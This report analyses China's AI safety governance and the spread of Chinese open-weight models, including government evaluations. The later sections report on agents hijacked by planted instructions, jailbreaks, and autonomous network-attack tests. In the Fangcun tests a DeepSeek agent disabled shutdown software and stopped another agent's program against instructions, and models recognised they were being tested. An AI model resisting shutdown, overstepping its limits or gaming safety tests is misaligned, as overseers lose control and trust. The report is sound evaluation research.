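- **Monitoring:** analyse data from the service and set up automatic alerts.
- **Response:** assess the incident, start the relevant plan, investigate, repair the damage and test the service.
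- **Review:** evaluate what happened and improve the plans.

Providers should report incidents at level 3 and above immediately, and milder ones through routine channels. If TC260 uses the usual Chinese numbering, with level 1 as the most severe, the immediate reporting requirement covers all but the mildest incidents.

A separate, binding rule on cybersecurity incidents sets firm reporting deadlines. It took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025). Most companies have four hours to inform the provincial cyberspace office of an incident serious enough to require a report, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues note that California's law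 on frontier AI allows 24 hours even when an incident poses an imminent risk of death.

If an intruder planted a backdoor in a company's chatbot, the company would probably have to report it under the binding rule, and the guidelines cover how to prepare for and recover from such an incident. It is less clear that the four-hour deadline would apply if the chatbot gave someone usable instructions for making a pathogen, since no one would have broken into the system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, though their reporting channels could eventually be used for more advanced dangers.

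An early case in 2026 showed that this kind of response can be fast but limited. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, while CNCERT warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or core business data. Officials could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

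### Company pledges, a safety association and red lines

In industry commitments made in December 2024, companies including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek promised to assess safety "before models and services are made public" and to continue testing afterwards, including through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Because the promise covers models as well as services, it applies even to weights that a developer publishes without a filing.

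The pledge was voluntary, and the state-backed industry alliance that organised it is not a regulator. In July 2025 companies, including five new signatories, signed an updated version that calls for closer assessment of abuse "in frontier fields".

The China AI Safety and Development Association convened the session at which companies signed the update. Leading Chinese institutions had launched the association around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible. The Carnegie Endowment linked the launch to more concrete Chinese discussion of catastrophic risks.

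Its Chinese name, though, describes it as a research network. The CAC kept the power to delay a chatbot's release. Geopolitechs expected a new China-led international AI organisation to take over its diplomatic role within months of its founding. The association was a modest result for anyone who had hoped the Party's July 2024 call would produce a state laboratory with authority over releases.

Concordia AI and the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in a document published in July 2025. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and has two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before going on. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release.

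A model crosses one of the framework's biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. To see how close a model is to that line, a developer can use WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. The framework also calls for predicting a model's abilities before training, testing it before launch and monitoring it afterwards.

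Knowledge tests are easy to repeat, but a high score does not prove that a novice could use the model to make a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues recommend trials that compare people working with and without the model, which would provide better evidence.

Developers of open models have to rely mostly on the yellow line. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its hosted chatbot can restrict access the same day, but once it has published a model's weights, it can't restrict access to them if the model is later found to cross the red line.

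### A proposal to make thresholds compulsory

Zhang and colleagues took up this approach in their November 2025 paper on frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company commits to taking certain measures if its models develop certain dangerous abilities. For example, it might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until safeguards prevent the model from doing so.

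The paper compares Chinese rules and voluntary frameworks with the European Union's code of practice, laws in California and New York, and the policies of Western companies. It then matches the parts of a safety policy to the four phases of China's emergency system. Comparing documents can show that the idea fits Chinese law and administrative habits, but not how much the policies would reduce the risk.

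The paper finds that the main gap is in prevention, since developers have no duty to look for catastrophic abilities during research or to decide in advance how to respond to them. It defines "catastrophic" as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

The paper proposes two additions to filing. A company would have to keep a safety policy that names several capability thresholds its current model has not reached and the safeguards planned for each. Its model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risk, perhaps the ones Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set them centrally. The paper also suggests that companies share information about threats and that cloud providers watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission.

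Zhang and colleagues concede that companies might test themselves leniently or hide bad results, and that thresholds work poorly for dangers nobody has foreseen. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put the duties into binding rules that would also apply to competitors.

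A more serious difficulty for open AI is that, if the tests become part of filing, developers could avoid them by using the exemption for open releases. The proposal would then be strictest with hosted chatbots, which developers can still correct after launch. Closing this gap would mean testing models before any public release, which would narrow the exemption.

### Does the guidance turn into rules?

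Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States. They have some evidence for this. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by September. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer also note that officials released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the United Nations a week later, which suggests they intended it for Chinese agencies and companies.

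The standard for filing chatbots is a better test of the argument than labels, which China already required for deepfakes before either version existed. The standard's May 2024 draft left out the February document's warning about long-term risks. After the September framework brought these risks back, *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, left open whether they would reach the final standards. TC260, which also wrote the guidance on extreme risks, could have included them in the final filing standard but left them out when it issued the standard in April 2025, seven months after version 1.0.

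Higher-level documents changed slightly. In October 2025 the legislature added language on AI risk monitoring and assessment to the Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI found no new binding obligations for developers in the revision, though the new language could give ministries a firmer legal basis for adding some later. The five-year plan that China adopted in 2026 repeats Xi's language on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the only risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. TC260 kept developing its own guidance and issued version 3.0 in September 2026.

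The guidance had little visible effect inside companies by the end of 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Eight of the twenty companies that signed in Seoul, not all of them Chinese, had broken the same promise. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, it is unclear how far officials can enforce even the stricter parts of the filing standard, because competition is fierce and new models arrive quickly.

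Companies may test more than they publish. DeepSeek reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities in 2025 but did not release the results. Private tests can still lead a company to fix or withhold a model, but outsiders cannot check its decision without the results. Some Chinese developers announced their own limits in late 2026.

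## 2025 and 2026: The spread of freely downloadable Chinese models

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, published the weights of R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders seemed surprised by how well their own developers had done. The leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster, and promised to improve the country's AI laws. Their confidence rose while the economy stayed weak. This was the only time since 2017 that Singer and Sheehan had seen these two influences pull policy in opposite directions, so they found it unusually hard to predict whether regulation would tighten.

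Abroad, R1 ended the common belief that Chinese developers were far behind. The best American open model had already lost its lead in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 overtook it, according to Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026). The report uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Serious commercial use came much later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

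### Releases and licences

Other Chinese companies soon followed DeepSeek, and some changed course entirely to do so, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in April 2025, and MiniMax released M1 in June. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, Harvard lecture, 2026).

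A licence sets the legal terms for using a model's weights. Under the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, anyone may change a model, sell it or build a product on it, as long as they keep the original notice. Several Chinese developers added conditions to their licences in 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | MIT |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
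| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | June 2026 | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | Own licence; large businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement above $20 million |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | August 2026 | Own licence; security review above $10 billion |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | By October 2026 | Own licence; separate agreement above $20 million a year, plus limits on use |

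The date for GLM-5.3 comes from Lambert. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists 4 September, perhaps because Zhipu launched the model before publishing its weights. Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November.

Most Chinese models are still easy to reuse. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences. But this figure gives obscure and flagship models equal weight, and the newer conditions apply to some of the strongest models. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms.

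### What download counts measure

Most public data on the spread of open models comes from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share them. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading language models there. Between March 2025 and March 2026, total downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, while the American total rose from 177 million to 723 million. Chinese models took the lead in the summer of 2025. Qwen models accounted for 942 million downloads, about four-fifths of the Chinese total.

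Newer figures are much larger, partly because they cover more models and websites. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, reports 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen on Hugging Face in 2026 by mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba puts Qwen's total across all platforms at over 3 billion. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) describes that as six months of downloads, while CCPIT describes it as the cumulative total. China's industry ministry puts downloads of all Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, but the People's Daily article reporting this figure, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), doesn't explain how it was calculated.

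Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. A developer's automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that copies a large model to its own servers and uses it to answer millions of customers adds only one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find that other data on use show the same trends.

Most downloads are of small models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), an account of a Hugging Face report, says that among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters make up 83 percent of downloads and those with over 100 billion make up 1 percent. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the tracked models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Download counts are therefore good evidence of what ordinary developers like to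 build with, but poor evidence of how far dangerous abilities have spread, because those abilities are more likely in the largest models and a single copy could be enough for someone to cause harm.

China's lead is less clear among large models. Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. GLM-5.3, also Chinese, reached more than three times its target after a week.

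### Derivatives, usage and foreign companies

A derivative is a model made by adapting an existing one. China's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) reports that developers had built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen by the end of November. Alibaba had claimed over 300,000 in August, but did not explain how it counted them.

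Derivatives are better evidence than downloads that developers rely on Qwen, because adapting a model takes more effort than downloading it. However, Lambert and Brand identify derivatives from a tag on each model's page, and they found a burst of spam even after filtering. Many derivatives have hardly any users, since 86 percent of all models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The count also excludes versions that companies adapt and keep private.

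American developers also build on Chinese models. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some adaptations were minor, such as converting a model to run well on AMD's chips.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, show usage more directly. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models' share of the tokens (words or parts of words) that leading open models processed there rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which includes closed models in its comparison, finds that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open models.

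OpenRouter's users are mostly developers willing to switch models for a better price, and the service does not handle requests sent directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. It also handles only part of the traffic to open models. People's Daily reports that Chinese models processed 119 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November. By August, Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was already processing more than twice that many tokens a week, based on the daily rate Cloutier and colleagues give, although not all of them were for Chinese models.

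According to a congressional investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses adapted versions of Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb runs the models on infrastructure in the United States. The investigators also looked at the delivery company DoorDash and at Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Three examples cannot show how common such use is among American companies, and the investigators found much of it hard to track.

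Much of these models' appeal comes from their price and quality. Zhipu charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charges $50 for Claude Fable 5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo. However, in Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes more to poor tools than to weak performance.

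### How much does regulation explain?

Zhu and colleagues read the Interim Measures as having allowed Chinese developers to publish weights without a filing since August 2023. The rush of strong releases began more than a year later, and Chinese models did not lead in downloads until the summer of 2025. The exemption did not change during that time, so it cannot explain the timing. American developers could also publish weights without such a filing, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed.

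Chips and money are better explanations. A developer needs chips to answer each user's request, and American export controls have made good ones scarce in China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, cites Chinese practitioners who put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. If a developer publishes its model's weights, companies such as Airbnb or Fireworks can supply the chips, and the model can reach far more users than the developer could serve alone.

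Chinese developers also have little income at home to protect. Graylin reports that text chatbots earn little in China and that foreign demand now drives growth. Publishing weights helps a company find foreign customers, but it also lets those customers use its models without paying it. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had paid no Chinese developer for the models they used. The conditions in Kimi K3's licence look like an attempt to recover some of this lost revenue from the largest companies that host the model. Alibaba can also profit by offering Qwen to business customers of its cloud service. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of such strategies as uncertain.

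Reputation is another motive, especially for DeepSeek, which has no conventional business model. Graylin attributes DeepSeek's valuation partly to its brand as a national champion, and in February 2026 it had more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation. A strong reputation probably helps a company recruit researchers, who like others to see and use their work, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on chips and revenue.

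Local governments give AI companies office space, some computing power and access to city leaders. Central officials judge those governments on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, and a company with closed models could contribute to all four. This support therefore helps explain why China has so many AI developers, but it does not explain why so many of them publish their models' weights.

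The national government has been more specific in encouraging openness. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Xi praised openness in his July 2026 speech. But developers told Graylin that they released open models more for commercial than political reasons, and that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models. They were speaking to American visitors at an official Chinese conference, so they had reason to play down the state's role. Commercial and political reasons are also hard to separate at DeepSeek, which the state partly owns and whose losses investors expect the state to cover.

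The exemption still matters because it keeps publication quick and cheap. Beijing officials reported that filing a chatbot took two months on average. If Moonshot had needed to wait that long before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model would have been about 153 days behind the closed frontier instead of 93, and would have lost most of its advantage over Amazon's Ergo. Moonshot could have reduced the delay by preparing its application early, though a serious test for cyber and biological dangers might have taken longer than today's filing. The best argument that regulation helped these models spread is therefore that Chinese officials chose not to obstruct releases that companies already wanted to make. They could reverse that choice, and by July 2026 they were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

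### What developers keep closed

Publishing a model's weights reveals much less than publishing a program's source code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases from around the world and found that none provided the recipe for its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Lambert contrasts open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM with fully open models that come with training data and code, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2.

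Researchers can test, retrain and inspect the internals of a downloaded model, but without the training data they cannot reproduce it or check what it was trained on. For example, they would find it hard to tell whether a model avoids a political subject because of what its developer removed from the data or because of later training. Chinese regulators can learn more through the algorithm registry and chatbot filings, but people who download the weights do not get those details.

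Some companies also withhold the weights of their best models. In August 2026 Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, which became popular on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model. In mid-November it launched a much more ambitious model, Qwen4-Max, which it claimed could rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not release the weights, Bloomberg reported. Other developers had already described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Since the same exemption covers both models, regulation does not explain why Alibaba released the weights of only one.

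### Alarm in Washington and the case for openness

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the most detailed hostile response, based on a seven-month investigation. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, describe open weights as a strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

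The report makes four main arguments. State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sell below cost. The developers also used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Newer licences show that cheap access may not last. Finally, criminals can use powerful open models. As an example, the report cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

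The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb's copies of Qwen run on American infrastructure, and Alibaba cannot switch them off or revoke their permissive licence. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment took years. Companies could still become dependent on Alibaba, because they may have to accept worse terms to get the next version. The chairmen's argument that derivatives are hard to trace is more convincing, because a hidden flaw in the original could pass into products whose users do not know where the model came from. Part of the chairmen's evidence is classified, which makes their report harder for outsiders to assess.

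*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a list of the AI components in each product, and an American programme to build competing open models. A bill advancing in Congress in September had a similar aim, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026), so much of Washington's response to Chinese open models is to develop more American ones.

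Supporters of open models stress who gains access to them. The commentator Evan Freidin argues in China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) that developers in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America can adapt Chinese models to their own languages at low cost instead of depending on a few American companies. He concedes that open weights can be misused. China Daily is a state newspaper, but there are real examples of what he describes, such as the model for Southeast Asian languages that Singapore's national AI programme built on Qwen.

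Openness also makes outside scrutiny easier. Lambert argues that it supports safety as well as science, since independent researchers can study a model without its developer's permission. The House report cites one result of this access, an American government assessment that ranked one of Zhipu's models as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. But outside researchers usually get the weights only when the public does, so they can warn people about a dangerous model but can't stop its release.

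## 2025 and 2026: Safety and censorship tests of open Chinese models

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks measured ability, but two results concerned safety. In a simulated environment, the testers gave AI agents a task and planted malicious instructions to divert them from it. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. Agents that followed them sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The testers also used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safety training. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared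 with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI isn't a neutral evaluator. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at which models it compared. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights, and the headline figures don't separate it from the closed ones, so they can't show whether DeepSeek's models were less safe than other open models or only less safe than closed ones.

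### GLM-5.2: better refusals, with a large gap

Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, did considerably better a year later. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on their own servers. They tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts than with other open-weight models, but fewer than with closed American ones.

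Whether GLM-5.2 refuses a cyber request depends heavily on how the tester asks. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on flawed software, step by step. Real attackers have no reason to announce their intentions, so the result on these ten tasks matters more. Security teams do the same work to test their own systems, and a model that refused all of it would be of little use to them, so the lack of refusals is only partly a failure.

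GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored how fully the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so the results don't show that it could help anyone make a weapon.

The American models tested were all closed and ran with the extra filters their developers add. GLM-5.2 ran without any such filters, as it would on a server its developer doesn't control. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker would face with each model. It is less useful for comparing Chinese and American safety training, because an American open-weight model would also lose its developer's filters when run by someone else.

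### Kimi K3 and cyberattacks

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised its weights by 27 July, which left outsiders little time to test the model before anyone could download it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, but they had no power to delay the release of the weights.

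The first test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model received a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and tried to build the most powerful attack it could. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious outcome was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

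The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real targets because nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had built in a path to the goal. Kimi K3's safeguards, however, didn't stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The testers had switched off the American developers' outer safeguards to measure their models' full ability. The hosted versions keep those safeguards, so the public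 can't get all 28.5 steps from them, but anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 and get its 17 steps.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures it by comparing open models with the older closed models they match. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The institute warns that these lags are weak evidence of how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

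Open models were also cheaper to run. According to UK AISI, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but the testers got it to comply by retrying a few times.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models depend on the tests used. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier on general ability, using benchmarks it had committed to before seeing the results. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models two months older. Developers have as much reason as governments to choose a flattering comparison, and CAISI's benchmarks included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

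A lag gives some protection, but only as long as defenders use the extra time. Test results also go out of date quickly. By November, Moonshot had replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and had removed cyberattack material from the new model's training data.

Open-weight models from outside China can be dangerous too. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent on one hacking benchmark, compared with 42.2 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and 40 percent on another, compared with 49.5 percent for gpt-oss. Chinese models accounted for more of the danger in 2026 mainly because Chinese companies released the strongest open-weight models.

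### What Chinese testers have found

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the most regular Chinese tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes results that CAICT released in July 2025 for 15 models, mainly on the safety of the code they write. Nine were Qwen models, four came from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". But it anonymised most of its results, so a company choosing a model might not be able to tell which ones were risky.

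Some of CAICT's findings agree with CAISI's. CAICT found that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it, and CAISI found the same weakness in DeepSeek. Two governments with opposite interests are unlikely to have made the same mistake, so the safest conclusion about that year's models is probably that their refusals were easy to get around.

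Another finding reflects Chinese priorities. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, reported that 6 percent of R1's chains of reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of "content security risk". R1 shows its reasoning to the user, so it might display forbidden material even when its final answer is acceptable. Researchers at Peking University also found that a short, harmless-looking phrase could make R1 reason endlessly, which would waste a provider's computing power.

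Public Chinese tests for loss of control are rarer. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several scenarios, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when the testers warned it that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when they also explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

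That drop suggests that the behavior came mostly from pursuing the task rather than from self-preservation, and Fangcun interprets it the same way. But the model didn't always follow instructions. In another long task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory after the testers had told it not to interfere. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing power or special access, so the group is more independent than CAICT, whose tests depend on companies volunteering. The published comparison is with older DeepSeek models, so it doesn't show whether 39 percent is unusual compared with American models.

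Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Others had noticed similar behaviour in Chinese models months earlier. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. Neo Research, the lab behind the finding, observed this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good results on deception or shutdown are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Tests of hacking ability are less affected because a model could hide its skill but can't fake a working attack.

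Chinese and Western experts are closer on what testing should look like than their governments' rhetoric suggests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had three co-leaders, from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. It recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It identifies misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing dangers now, and describes the conditions for catastrophe as still poorly understood.

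Official practice does not yet reflect this. According to the law professor Zhang Linghan, cited in ChinAI, Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. The authorities started building a national safety benchmark in July 2026, but according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the concerns it addresses are data leaks and hallucinations.

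Chinese companies publish few safety results themselves. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers by mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. Many of the 857 models must be minor variants, for which nobody would expect a separate report. Even so, nine is a very small number for an industry whose largest companies promised in 2024 to assess safety before making models public.

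### Measuring political censorship

Researchers have measured political censorship more thoroughly than most other safety questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on Chinese social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

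The Chinese models refused from 10 percent (ChatGLM) to 60 percent (Baichuan) of the questions asked in Chinese, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Unlike a refusal, an inaccurate answer may not alert users that they need to look elsewhere. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

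To check whether the Chinese models simply knew less about these subjects, Pan and Xu asked 30 less sensitive questions, on which the difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in 2023. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the censorship, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

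Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used newer models and a neater design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. If a model refuses to help with a petition in Beijing but helps with the same petition in Washington, general caution can't be the reason. The rates of outright refusal in English were:

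| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | Under 1% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 37% | 22% | 22% |

The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests for help with organising people, compared with 33 percent of requests for help with expressing an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests even when the organising was in support of the government. Earlier research similarly found that censors on Chinese social media were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. The models were less selective than those censors, however, as they also refused 42 percent of requests that involved criticising a government but not organising anyone.

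American models showed a weaker version of both patterns, so caution about China isn't unique to Chinese developers. Political slant isn't unique to them either. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found marked differences in values even among the American models. Differing in values isn't the same as withholding facts, but it means that an American model isn't a neutral baseline.

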